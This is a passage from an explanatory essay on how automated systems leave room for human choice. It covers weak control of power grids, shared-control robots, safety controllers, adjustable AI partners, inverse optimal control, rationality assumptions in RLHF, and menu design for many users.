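where *v* is the computed action, *r* the target, *y* the measured result and *u* the households' choices. *P*(*u*) is the effect those choices should have according to the operator's model, and *K* converts the required correction into an action. The measured result is *P*(*u*) plus any outside disturbance *w*, so *P*(*u*) cancels and leaves *v* = *K*(*r* − *w*). In the example, the controller already expects a total of 16, so a reading of 16 doesn't change its request. If it measures 15, it treats the missing kilowatt as a disturbance and asks for 5 per cent more.

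The households' choices therefore have no effect on the computed action and can't set off a growing oscillation. Inoue and Gupta prove that if the equipment and the rule *K* are each stable on their own, the whole system is stable whatever people choose. Stable here means that a disturbance with limited total energy causes a response with limited total energy.

The theorem holds even if people are irrational or inconsistent, as long as they stay within the set and choose quickly compared with how fast the equipment responds. The operator's model must also be exact. If the homes save less than it predicts, part of each choice looks like a disturbance and affects the next request after all.

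A system that always delivers 16 kilowatts instead of 20 is stable but inaccurate. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the margin, from 2 kilowatts at 10 per cent to 4 at 20 per cent. Inoue and Gupta suggest first designing *K* for the best performance when the person has no choice, then widening the set of choices until the worst-case error reaches the operator's limit.

### The shape of the set

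Two sets with the same worst-case error can differ greatly in how useful they are to the person. Inoue and Gupta propose an algorithm that reshapes the set to suit her. It first offers her a short line of actions that passes through the computed one. If she picks a point between the ends, going further in either direction would have cost her more. Her favourite action must then lie on the plane that crosses the line at right angles at that point, provided that her cost rises equally fast in all directions. The algorithm then tilts the line and repeats. When she controls three actions, three such planes are enough to locate her favourite. The algorithm then points the line towards it and makes the line as long as the error limit allows.

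They tested this in a simulation with three actions and a disturbance that would have pushed the output to 3.5 without control. The controller with no choice brought the output to zero, and both weak controllers kept it within the limit of 0.2. The simulated person's cost was highest with no choice, lower with a fixed set, and lowest with the reshaped set.

The published formulas make it possible to calculate how much she gains once the system has settled.

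| What the controller offers | Largest output error | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 0 | 17.8 |
| The original fixed line | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| A line pointing at her favourite action | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| The best line for her within the same limit | 0.2 | 9.6 |

The algorithm's line helps her little because it moves straight towards her favourite, which also disturbs the output, so she can go only 3.5 per cent of the way. The best line combines changes whose effects on the output nearly cancel. For example, raising the second action by 4 and lowering the third by 1 leaves the output unchanged. A designer who wants to give people more freedom should look for such combinations before accepting a larger error.

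In the power example, the homes could divide the 20 kilowatts however they like, as long as the total stays the same. Shibasaki, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Control Approach to Consumer-Preferred Energy Management*, prove that the total settles exactly at its target when homes have this freedom, again assuming an exact model. They simulated five air-conditioned houses, some of which found saving power much more burdensome than others. The total followed its target equally well whether the split was equal or chosen by the houses, but letting the houses choose lowered their total burden.

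Shibasaki and colleagues describe the consumers' decisions as selfish, but their simulation minimised the sum of all five costs. If the houses have to save 10 units between them, choosing the split with the lowest total cost reduces that total from 200 to about 135. This uses the paper's cost formulas but ignores its cap on each house's saving. The house that finds saving easiest now saves 6.3 units instead of 2, and its cost rises from 16 to 78. A selfish household would refuse unless the others paid it, so the operator also needs a rule for dividing the required saving.

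### Robots that help towards a goal

A household under weak control can see the range it may choose from, but a robot's user often can't see the limits on their choices. Many robots blend their own movement with the user's. Hagenow and colleagues found blending in 32 of 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024; only optimisation was more common. In a common version, the robot predicts which object the user is reaching for and takes a larger share of control as it becomes more confident.

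Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, compared blending with a method that helps towards several goals at once. The robot uses the person's joystick movements to estimate the probability of each goal, then makes the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost. If a cup and a block are both ahead, moving forward helps with either, so the robot can start before it knows which one the person wants.

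Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up three objects. They were significantly faster with the newer method and used the joysticks less. But when asked to rate their preference from 1 (blending) to 7 (the newer method), they averaged 2.9. With so few people, this was not significantly different from the neutral score of 4, so the study found no clear preference.

People who preferred the newer method sometimes let the robot do most of the task and only corrected its course. Those who preferred blending often steered against the newer method, and one complained of unplanned motion. More practice might have changed some minds, since each person made only three recorded grasps with each system and one began to like the newer method while learning it.

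Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, offer an explanation for this kind of dissatisfaction. Suppose there is a cup at one end of a table and a block 100 centimetres away at the other. If the robot gives the block a 0.7 probability of being the user's goal, it heads for the probability-weighted average position, 70 centimetres from the cup. The joystick changes only the probabilities, so the user is moving an invisible target that the robot follows. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car whose speed you can control only through cruise control.

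The user also can't move the robot's hand to every position. For example, she can't use the joystick to move it 20 centimetres past the block to look behind it, because the target always lies between the two objects.

Changing her mind can be slow too. Each step she pushes towards the block adds to the robot's confidence in it, without limit. After 50 steps, she would have to push equally hard the other way for about 50 steps before the robot favoured the cup. Aronson and Short suggest letting old evidence fade. If the robot keeps 90 per cent of its accumulated evidence at each step, seven steps in the other direction are enough, however long she pushed before.

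They didn't test this explanation on users, and it applies to a simplified robot in open space. The robot in the 2015 study also had a penalty for departing from the user's command, which should have given people somewhat more direct control.

### Stepping in only near danger

A robot doesn't need to infer a person's goal if its only job is to prevent accidents. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, describe a system that predicts the results of about 10,000 possible inputs at every step, up to 100 times a second. It discards those that would end in an accident and applies whichever remaining input is closest to the person's own, so a safe command goes through almost unchanged.

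Twenty people operated a simulated race car and a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot. Their only task was to keep the car on the road and the robot upright. With assistance, they avoided accidents more often and for longer on both machines. They said they strongly preferred the assistance and felt little frustration.

People responded more favorably to this system than to Javdani and colleagues' method, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Here the alternative was no help with machines that beginners find hard to control, and no trial lasted more than 30 seconds. The system also rejects some safe commands because it assumes that the person will keep giving nearly the same input. For example, it may block a sharp turn even when the driver plans to straighten up afterward.

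Sperilă, Olaru and Drobot (2025), in *Set-based and Dynamical Feedback-augmented Hands-off Control*, prove a guarantee for a related design. In lane keeping, for example, such a controller might leave the driver alone while the car is within 40 centimetres of the lane's centre. If the car leaves that range, the controller takes over, brings it back to within 25 centimetres and then returns control. The inner boundary prevents the system from switching rapidly on and off at the 40-centimetre line. Under the theorem's conditions, the car never crosses an outer limit of, say, 60 centimetres, and the controller always returns control within a fixed maximum time.

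The theorem covers any steering within a known range, but it requires an accurate linear model of the car and known limits on measurement errors and other disturbances. While the controller is acting, it replaces the driver's input entirely. Broad and colleagues' method would instead apply the safe command closest to what the driver wanted, which is probably less jarring.

### Settings for an AI partner

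People can also choose an AI partner's behaviour in advance. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI cook and deliver soup together. To make the AI adjustable, they trained it with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs and varied these at random. They gave the AI the current values as input, and it learned to behave differently under each.

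In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same partner. One version let them encourage, discourage or stay neutral about two jobs, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. Another had fixed settings they could see, and the third had hidden settings. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-point scale.

At the same score, people rated the adjustable partner 0.94 points more effective and 0.83 points more enjoyable than the one with visible fixed settings. These differences are small on such a scale, but they are similar to the effect of delivering about one and a half extra dishes. People found the adjustable partner no more predictable than the one with visible fixed settings, but they found both more predictable than the one with hidden settings. Failing to follow the settings hurt a partner's ratings more when the person had chosen them.

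These results don't show that control improved performance, because the comparison adjusts for the score. In some cases, players' choices may have lowered the score. In three of the five kitchens, players tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better and players earned a bonus for every dish. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people value a predictable partner more than a few extra dishes. But the players may not have known which settings scored best, since they had tried the adjustable partner for only three rounds in each kitchen before making their final choice.

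An earlier experiment with 59 people tested the training method separately from the controls. They played with the same kind of adjustable AI, set to neutral with its controls hidden, and with a conventionally trained AI. The adjustable AI scored higher in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in those four. Training an AI to accept different settings may therefore make it a better partner even for people who never change them.

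### Drivers who exploit cautious cars

The main objection to permissive systems is that people will learn to take advantage of them. Broad and colleagues saw a mild form of this when participants drove at the edge of safety to test the assistance but were much more careful without it. In *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) model a more serious case, in which human drivers learn that self-driving cars always yield.

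In their simulation, a human driver and a self-driving car meet on a narrow road with gravel beside it. If both slow down, both can stay on the paved road. If the car slows down but the human drives on at full speed, the car moves onto the gravel to keep its safety distance and might crash there. The table shows the payoffs for one version of this game and the probability of an accident in each encounter.

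| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 65.5 each; risk 0.078% | Driver 17.9, car 96.8; risk 0.109% |
| Driver drives on | Driver 96.8, car 17.9; risk 0.109% | −69.2 each; risk 0.147% |

If the car always yields, a driver gets a payoff of 96.8 by driving on and 65.5 by yielding. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under several standard models of how people learn from payoffs, the share of drivers who yield then falls to zero. The risk in each encounter rises by about 40 per cent, from 0.078 per cent when everyone yields to 0.109 per cent, even though the car still always yields.

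They propose that the car should yield less often when too few drivers yield, so that drivers no longer benefit from driving on. With these payoffs, yielding and driving on are equally good for the driver when the car yields in about 74 per cent of encounters. The car yields slightly less often than that until drivers learn to yield, then settles at 74 per cent. The risk falls to 0.086 per cent. The average driver's payoff also falls, from 96.8 to 52.9, while the car's rises from 17.9 to 73.8.

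This remedy is hard to recommend for real roads. In this simulation, a car that drives on ignores its safety distance, so the manufacturer would have to program cars to do this in about a quarter of encounters. The method also depends on knowing the drivers' payoffs and on drivers learning as the model assumes.

The problem is more plausible than the remedy. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which most people eventually stopped cooperating with bots that always cooperated. But their own evidence comes from a model rather than real traffic, and the simulated drivers ignore the risk of a crash when they choose. In two of the four types of encounter they study, it is also safer for one side to exploit the other by driving on than for both to yield, for example because two hesitant drivers spend longer on a road with falling rocks.

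### Which guarantees survive

A guarantee still holds after a person adapts if its proof covers everything she might do, including what she learns to do later. The grid operator's guarantee meets this condition as long as the model is exact and households stay within their range. But if every household learns to pick the smallest cut, the total cut will be 16 kilowatts every day, so the operator should plan for that worst case rather than for the average of the first few weeks.

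The same distinction applies to the other designs.

| Design | What still holds when people adapt | What may get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off region | The outer limit, for any input in the assumed range | How often the controller takes over |
| Stepping in near danger | Protection from accidents that the system predicts correctly | How close people go to the edge |
| Car that always yields | The car's own caution in each encounter | The number of encounters in which a driver pushes ahead |

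Designs that rely on a model of the person give weaker guarantees. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) describes a shared controller that adapts to the person, but the controller's calculations are valid only when she behaves optimally according to the cost function in the model. If she starts to test the controller or changes her aims, the system has to estimate her cost function again and may be unstable in the meantime.

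Reshaping the set also gives people a reason to act strategically. Inoue and Gupta expect households to disclose their choices willingly, because only the households benefit from a better set. But a household that knows how the algorithm works could choose something it doesn't want today to get a more convenient range tomorrow, much as the horror fan ignored the comedies she liked. The stability theorem would still hold, since every choice is within the set, but the algorithm's estimate of the household's favourite action would be wrong.

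The theorems here don't cover households that ignore the range altogether, as many Californian households did with their thermostat schedules. When households might do this, a wider range may be the safer choice. Suppose a 5 per cent margin annoys three of the ten households so much that they drop out, and the rest make the smallest cut allowed. The total cut is then 13.3 kilowatts. If all ten accept a 20 per cent margin, the total is at least 16 kilowatts.

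## Estimating one person's preferences and costs

A grid operator can let households choose from a range without knowing the reasons for their choices. Designing a steering assistant that turns the wheel at the same time as the driver is harder, because the right amount of help depends on what she wants and how much effort she will make. Engineers therefore estimate her cost function from her behaviour and use the estimate to design the assistant.

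### Working backwards from actions

Inverse optimal control looks for a cost function that a person's observed actions would minimise. It reverses optimal control, which starts with a cost function and finds the actions that minimise it. For a driver, the engineer records the car's position, the driver's steering and the system's steering. The engineer must also know how the car responds to the wheel and choose a general form for the cost, usually squared error plus squared effort, with an unknown weight on each part.

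In the lane-keeping example, let the driver's cost be

*q*(*h* + *s* − *T*)² + *h*²

where *T* is how far left she would like to sit and *q* is how much she minds missing that position, compared with effort. Her best response is *h* = *q*(*T* − *s*)/(*q* + 1). If she steers 15 centimetres to the left unassisted, *T* = 30 with *q* = 1 fits, and so does *T* = 20 with *q* = 3. If she also steers 20 against a push of 10 to the right, only *T* = 30 and *q* = 1 fit both observations.

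More observations can't remove every ambiguity. Doubling a whole cost function leaves every best response unchanged, so engineers fix one weight (here, effort at 1) and estimate the others relative to it. The method can show how a person trades error against effort. It can't show how her discomfort compares with anyone else's costs, so the designer of the office heating system would still have to decide that.

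### The Karlsruhe steering experiment

Most estimates of this kind come from people working alone. In *Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization*, Inga, Eitel and colleagues tested whether such an estimate still holds when a machine helps. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 42 people turned a steering wheel to keep a marker on a line that scrolled down a screen. Each person did two four-minute runs in random order, one alone and one with a motor that gently turned the wheel towards the line.

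The researchers estimated each person's weights from about 15 seconds near the end of each run. Nobody steers perfectly, so they assumed that movements with a higher cost were less probable, and chose the weights that made the recorded movement most probable. The weight on error relative to effort differed clearly between the two runs. The published test statistic implies that this weight changed in the same direction for at least 40 of the 42 people.

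For the one participant whose recordings the paper shows, the weights estimated from the unassisted run predicted the marker's path well in both runs, but not how hard the participant turned the wheel in the assisted run. An engineer who checked only the path would miss this error. It matters because the motor and the person act on each other through the wheel, and a wrong prediction of the person's force can make them work against each other.

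It is less clear that people's preferences changed. The method treats the motor's force as fixed, although the motor was reacting to the wheel's position. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the driver has learned that the system cancels half of whatever she does. Her best choice is to steer 12 centimetres, and the system pushes back by 6. An engineer who treats that 6 as fixed, and knows that she wants 30, will calculate *q* = 0.5 instead of 1. The estimate of her concern for accuracy has halved only because she allowed for the system's reaction and the engineer did not. Either way, Inga and colleagues have good reason to recommend estimating the weights while the assistance is running.

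### A game played over time

Engineers often use a linear-quadratic differential game to account for the system's reactions. It is like the office temperature game but runs continuously. "Linear" means the car's motion is a weighted sum of its current state and both sides' inputs, and "quadratic" means each side minimises squared error plus squared effort, added up over time.

Suppose a car is *x* centimetres from its line, and the driver and the system each move it back at some speed. The driver's cost at each moment is 3*x*² plus her speed squared, and the system's is *qx*² plus its own speed squared. In equilibrium each side corrects in proportion to the error, the driver at *k*(driver) centimetres per second for every centimetre and the system at *k*(system). These two numbers, called gains, satisfy

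*k*(driver)² + 2*k*(driver)*k*(system) = 3

*k*(system)² + 2*k*(driver)*k*(system) = *q*

These are simple examples of coupled Riccati equations. Each contains both gains, so the engineer has to solve them together. The driver's total future cost from distance *x* is *k*(driver)*x*². Her cost accumulates at the rate (3 + *k*(driver)²)*x*², and her remaining cost falls at the rate 2*k*(driver)[*k*(driver) + *k*(system)]*x*². Setting these rates equal gives her equation. With several measurements, such as position and angle, the unknowns become matrices.

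The driver's gain is √3, or about 1.73, when she drives alone. With a system that weights error as she does (*q* = 3), her gain and the system's are both 1. Her gain is lower even though her cost function is the same.

### The circular design problem

Suppose the engineer wants a combined gain of 2. The driver's gain alone is 1.73, so the engineer adds a system with a gain of 0.27. The driver then reduces her gain to 1.48, so the total is only 1.75, and almost all of the system's gain has replaced her effort instead of adding to it. The system needs a gain of 1 to reach the target, and the engineer can find that number only by predicting how the driver will respond.

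If her cost function is known and fixed, solving the two equations together is enough. But if the estimated cost changes with the assistance, as in Karlsruhe, the engineer needs the measured cost to design the system and can't measure it until the system exists. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

*Limited Information Shared Control* (Varga, Inga and Hohmann, 2022) addresses a related problem, that the system may be unable to measure what the person is working on. In the paper's example, software steers a tractor while a person uses a joystick to guide a long hydraulic arm along the roadside. The tractor could help by moving slightly towards where the arm needs to be, but it has no sensor for the arm's error. The person can see the error and reacts to it, so their joystick movements carry information about it. The controller combines those movements with its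 own steering into a substitute for the missing measurement.

Sixteen people with no professional experience tried three controllers on a simulator, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Tractor controller | Arm's error (root mean square) | Rated helpfulness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the arm | 0.50 m | 3.5 |
| Infers the arm's error from the joystick | 0.35 m | 7.0 |
| Measures the arm's error directly | 0.33 m | 7.8 |

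The improvement over the controller that ignored the arm was statistically significant. Varga and colleagues' test doesn't establish their other conclusion, that inferring the error works as well as measuring it. An equivalence test requires both P values to be below the chosen limit, here 0.05, and theirs were 0.15 and 0.43. The observed gap was only about 2 centimetres, but the study was too small to rule out a larger one.

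For this controller, the researchers avoided the circular problem by choosing one cost function in advance for all operators. They suggest that assuming everyone has the same costs may explain some of the remaining differences between the two cooperative controllers, and that estimating each operator's costs could help.

The adaptive controller in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* does estimate them, while the person works. It repeats three steps:

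1. It estimates both sides' gains from recent movements, giving older measurements less and less weight.
2. It works backwards through the Riccati equations to find cost functions that would produce those gains.
3. It chooses a new cost function for the automation, so that the predicted equilibrium does best by a "global objective" that the designers have set.

The controller therefore doesn't need to know in advance how the person will respond to assistance. It measures the response and adjusts again.

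In a two-minute simulation of a similar vehicle, the operator's weight on the arm's error fell from 50 to 0.5 halfway through, to represent fatigue or poor visibility. A controller that updated itself every second took over more of the work, and the arm's error was about a tenth of what it was with a fixed controller. A joystick demonstration with a real person also showed closer tracking, but it included no statistical test. Several cost functions may fit the same gains, in which case the estimate depends on the algorithm's starting guess.

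An operator may also care less about precision because the verge is empty and a rough cut will do. The adaptive controller would respond as it does to fatigue, by increasing its control effort to reach the accuracy its designers wanted.

### How noisily a person is assumed to choose

A person's behaviour also varies when neither their costs nor the system has changed. Models of choice usually represent this variation with a rationality parameter, β. In these models, a person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value to them). At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option they value most. The formula used to model annotators who compare two chatbot responses is the special case β = 1.

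A wrong β can badly distort the inferred preference. Suppose a driver thinks the view from the coast road is worth *v* extra minutes of travel. When the coast road takes *t* minutes longer than the motorway, she chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(*v* − *t*)])

Her navigation app records that she takes the coast road three times out of four when it is five minutes longer. The formula gives *v* = 5 + 1.1/β. If the app uses β = 1, it estimates that the view is worth about 6 minutes to her. If her choices are much noisier, with β = 0.1, the view is worth 16 minutes. With the 6-minute estimate, the app would stop suggesting the coast road when it took ten minutes longer, although she would still choose it about 65 per cent of the time. Offering it to her a few times at ten minutes would reveal the error.

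Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), estimated β from data instead of assuming it. They first gave a person a known goal, such as a set of points for crossing squares of different colours, and asked for feedback based on that goal. Since they knew the right answers, they could find the β that made the person's answers most probable. They then used this β to infer goals that were not given to the algorithm.

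In simulations, the fitted value of β worked almost as well as the true one, while the usual default of 1 did much worse when feedback was very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the algorithm then treats every mistake as strong evidence of what the person prefers. If someone picks an option worth 2 units less to them than the alternative, the probability of that choice under their true preferences is 12 per cent at β = 1, but about 1 in 22,000 at β = 5, so an algorithm that assumes β = 5 will almost rule out those preferences after one such mistake.

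Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low estimate of β. That makes sense when overconfidence is the main danger, but it isn't always safe. If the driver's real β were 1 and the app assumed 0.1, it would value the view at 16 minutes instead of 6 and send her on long detours.

Seven people then gave real feedback by steering through a grid with slippery controls and by comparing pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from their steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request, since it learns more from comparisons when people are error-prone and more from demonstrations when people are precise.

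A single number can't represent every kind of error. In the simulations, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, though less than knowing their bias would have. It didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The calibration also assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal as with their own. A driver may take less care when earning points in a study than when driving home, and the fitted β would then be too low.

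### Letting users tune the assistance

Another approach is to let the person find the best setting, so nobody has to write down their cost function. Gopinath, Jain and Argall tried this in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016) with a robotic arm designed for people with severe motor impairments. The robot blended its own movement with the user's joystick command according to how confident it was about the user's goal. Users could ask for "more" or "a little less" help, and an operator then adjusted how early the robot stepped in and how much control it could take.

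The 17 participants included four men with spinal cord injuries. After trying the minimum, middle and maximum settings, each participant tuned the arm once for reaching to grasp an object and once for reaching to scoop with a spoon. Tuning took about ten minutes on average, and everyone settled on a level they were happy with.

People often did not choose the most efficient level of help. In 14 of the 34 rounds, the setting they chose required more switching between joystick modes than the maximum setting, and in seven it was slower. The timing result is weak because each average came from only three attempts, and a few would differ by that much by chance. The changes between tasks are more informative. The injured participants asked for more help on the second task and became faster, while the uninjured ones asked for less and became slower. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that some people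 gave up performance to keep more control.

That is plausible for the uninjured group, who could manage without much help and may have enjoyed the task more that way. But they may also have reduced the help because they felt more skilled after practice, and misjudged how much worse they would do with less of it. The study also reports that tuning made the injured group's times statistically equivalent to the others'. The difference was no longer significant, but with only four injured people, this is weak evidence that the groups had become equal.

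Tuning can account for things an engineer might never think to measure, such as the user's pride in doing the task themselves. It suits a robotic arm because each attempt takes a minute or two and the user feels the result at once. However, tuning doesn't show why the user prefers a setting. If the arm gets a new gripper or the user's strength declines, the user has to tune it again, whereas a good estimate of their costs might predict the new setting.

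### Teaching people to fit the model

A designer can also keep the same algorithm and change how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a family of methods that learn a goal from people's feedback. The study used short clips of a delivery car on a grid. The car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

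Suppose a car loses one point per move and gains one per coin. In one clip it makes three moves away from its destination and picks up a coin on the last, and in another it makes three moves straight towards the destination. The first clip scores −2 and the second −3, so someone who adds up the points prefers the first. Someone who judges by regret, meaning the points lost compared with the best possible decisions, prefers the second. The detour wastes three moves out and three back but gains one coin, so its regret is 5. An algorithm that assumes a person uses one rule will misinterpret their choice if they use the other.

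The researchers tried to move some people towards one rule or the other, and compared them with people who were only asked which path they preferred.

| What the researchers did | Moved answers towards adding up points? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's points or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Trained them in one game and tested them in another | Yes | No |
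| Asked about "immediate outcomes" or "decision-making" | Slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

An algorithm can learn a better goal from influenced answers than from the same number of uninfluenced ones. In eight of the ten comparisons, including two from a version of the game with random events, the goal learned from influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often. Training and rewording could work in practice, but displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept because a designer who could calculate them would already know the person's goal.

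These interventions can also fail. People trained to add up points did so, but the algorithm learned a worse goal from their answers. Those who had to calculate regret and then learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, and their answers didn't change. In the version with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule shifted people significantly towards the regret rule instead. Except in the tests with displayed numbers, each condition had only nine or ten people, after the researchers excluded many who misunderstood the game.

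Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could make that distinction because they had assigned the points. When the preferences are a person's own, there are no assigned points to check whether training has clarified or replaced them.

Some researchers doubt that people always have a fixed preference to protect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check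 whether answers reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. If the answers don't, training people to follow a rule may create the preference that the algorithm then infers.

This objection is serious for unfamiliar questions about which people have no firm view, but weaker for a driver who feels uncomfortable near lorries every day. Wu's participants saw only one response on the explanation page, so some may have forgotten which they had picked, and 40 per cent showed some awareness of the swaps. But even a firm preference doesn't determine how someone should judge a clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people's answers also depend on how capable they think the system is. Someone who expects the delivery car to get lost may prefer the certain coin, while the regret rule assumes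 the car could drive perfectly from any point.

The choice of rule also affects what the algorithm can learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that someone can think winning a lottery is better than losing and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A question about outcomes reveals the first opinion, and a question about decisions reveals the second. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer, which would give the algorithm more information than either alone and make it less important for the designer to pick the right rule in advance.

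## One system for many different users

When several people share one setting, knowing each person's preferences perfectly still doesn't settle what the setting should be. Suppose three quarters of the people in an office want the room at 19 degrees and a quarter want it at 23. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their target, the setting with the lowest average loss is the average target, 20 degrees. The majority then have a loss of 1 and the minority a loss of 9. The average loss is 3, which is the variance of the targets, and any other setting would add its squared distance from 20 to that average.

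A low average loss can hide people who would be better off without the system. Suppose everyone could instead use a fan or heater at their own desk, with a loss of 5. At 20 degrees, the average loss is 3, but the minority's loss is more than 5. At 21 degrees, the average rises to 4, but both groups have a loss of 4 and so do better than they would with a fan or heater. Song and colleagues use the term uplift for when every type of user does better with the system than alone. If the fans and heaters reduced everyone's loss to 4, no single temperature would achieve uplift.

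The mathematics doesn't determine whether to pick 20 or 21. A designer who cares only about the total will pick 20, but one who needs the minority to keep using the system has both a practical and a moral reason to pick 21.

### Menus that make mistakes harder

A system can also narrow the options and leave the decision to the user. In Song and colleagues' model, an algorithm picks a short menu from a longer list, and the person takes whichever item on the menu looks best to her. Either may misrank the items by chance.

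Alice, for example, is choosing among three routes and mistakenly ranks the second-best above her favourite one time in ten. She never misplaces the worst route, so she picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time when choosing alone. An algorithm that shares her true ranking and offers her the top two leaves her at 90 per cent, because she can still confuse them. An algorithm that wrongly ranks the worst route second offers her the favourite and the worst, so she picks her favourite every time.

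The misaligned menu is riskier if Alice might also choose the worst route by mistake. Suppose the routes take 30, 32 and 50 minutes. With the best two on the menu, she chooses the slower one 10 per cent of the time and loses 2 minutes, an average loss of 0.2 minutes per trip. With the best and worst, a mistake adds 20 minutes, so this menu is better only if she makes it less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who chooses almost at random should want an aligned algorithm, because she may end up with any route on the menu.

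Song and colleagues prove that if a person values only her favourite item, the ideal algorithm ranks that item first and the others in the reverse of her own order. More generally, swapping two items in the algorithm's ranking helps her if both are worthless to her, and hurts her if it moves her favourite down. These results assume that a ranking becomes less likely whenever it puts a pair in the wrong order, that the algorithm's mistakes are independent of hers, and that the order of the menu doesn't influence her, though it often influences real people.

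### When a little randomness is fairer

With many types of user, the algorithm that maximises average welfare has no noise. A noisy algorithm shows different menus at different times, so its average welfare is an average over those menus. At least one menu must be at least as good as that average, so the designer can show that one every time. This assumes that the designer knows how common each type is and can choose any menu. If the algorithm's ranking is fixed and suits only 1 per cent of users, some noise can raise average welfare by occasionally showing the other 99 per cent something they want.

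Uplift sometimes requires noise even with the best ranking. Suppose there are 100 items and three equally common types of user. One type values only item A, another only B and the third only C. All of them are so bad at finding the item they value that they choose almost at random. The menu holds two items. In the table, the noisy algorithm follows the one in Song and colleagues' proof, which ranks A first half the time, B a quarter of the time and C an eighth of the time.

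| What users see | A's fans succeed | B's fans succeed | C's fans succeed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Two items from the noisy ranking | 38% | 28% | 16% | 27% |
| Always A, B and C | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Any fixed menu of two leaves at least one type with nothing. The noisy ranking helps all three types but lowers the average. A third place on the menu would help all three without noise or a lower average, so a designer should check whether the menu could be longer before adding randomness. Noise also helps every type only on average over many menus. About two thirds of the time, C's fans don't see C, which matters little for films but a lot for a decision that someone makes once.

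Song and colleagues also tested three-item menus using about 5,000 people's rankings of five kinds of sushi. The menu with the highest average welfare usually benefited far fewer people than the menu designed to benefit as many as possible. A menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well on both measures. As people became more accurate, any fixed menu eventually helped fewer of them, because a shorter list cannot help someone who always recognises her favourite and may leave it out. The rankings were real, but the researchers simulated people's mistakes in choosing and assigned values by rank, as if everyone were equally picky.

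Experiments with real decisions show that menus can help unevenly. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people short lists of likely answers to difficult classification tasks, and the lists improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Making every group's lists equally likely to contain the right answer widened the gap, because the harder cases then needed longer lists, which help people less. Lists of equal length worked better. The groups here were the cases being judged, not the people using the lists, but a designer who wants uplift for users also can't assume that treating everyone equally by one measure will benefit everyone.

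### Personalised models under competition

If each user could have her own version of the system, nobody would need to compromise, but the company that makes it may have other aims. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition between companies can protect users when no company shares their preferences.

In their setup, the AI providers first commit to how their models will converse. Each user then picks the best provider for her and decides how to act on what she learns. A personalised model can follow different rules for different users, while an anonymous one follows the same rule for everyone.

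The main assumption, Weak Market Alignment, requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. It also requires each user's payoff to be a weighted sum of the providers' terms for her, with no negative weights. For example, the owner of one medical chatbot may want a patient to choose the cheapest treatment, while the owner of another may want the fastest. If the patient cares about both cost and speed, her payoff can be a weighted sum of the owners' terms for her, even though neither owner shares both of her aims.

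With personalised models, every user then does at least as well in every Nash equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned model that knew only what all these providers know. To see why, suppose a patient is doing worse. Either provider could offer her the aligned model, and she would switch to it without affecting other users. In equilibrium neither provider gains by doing so, so neither provider's term for her would rise. Her payoff is a weighted sum of those terms, so it couldn't rise either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse. The guarantee holds approximately if the condition does.

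The argument fails for anonymous models because a provider can't make an offer to one user without making it to all of them. In a version of Collina and colleagues' counterexample, two growers each want to know which of 100 crops will sell best. The right crop is worth 1 to a grower, planting nothing is worth 0.05, and a wrong crop is worth 0. Two AI providers both know the answer. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if grower 1 picks the right crop and 0.75 if grower 2 plants nothing. Provider 2's interests are the reverse.

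| Who learns the answer | Grower 1 | Grower 2 | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
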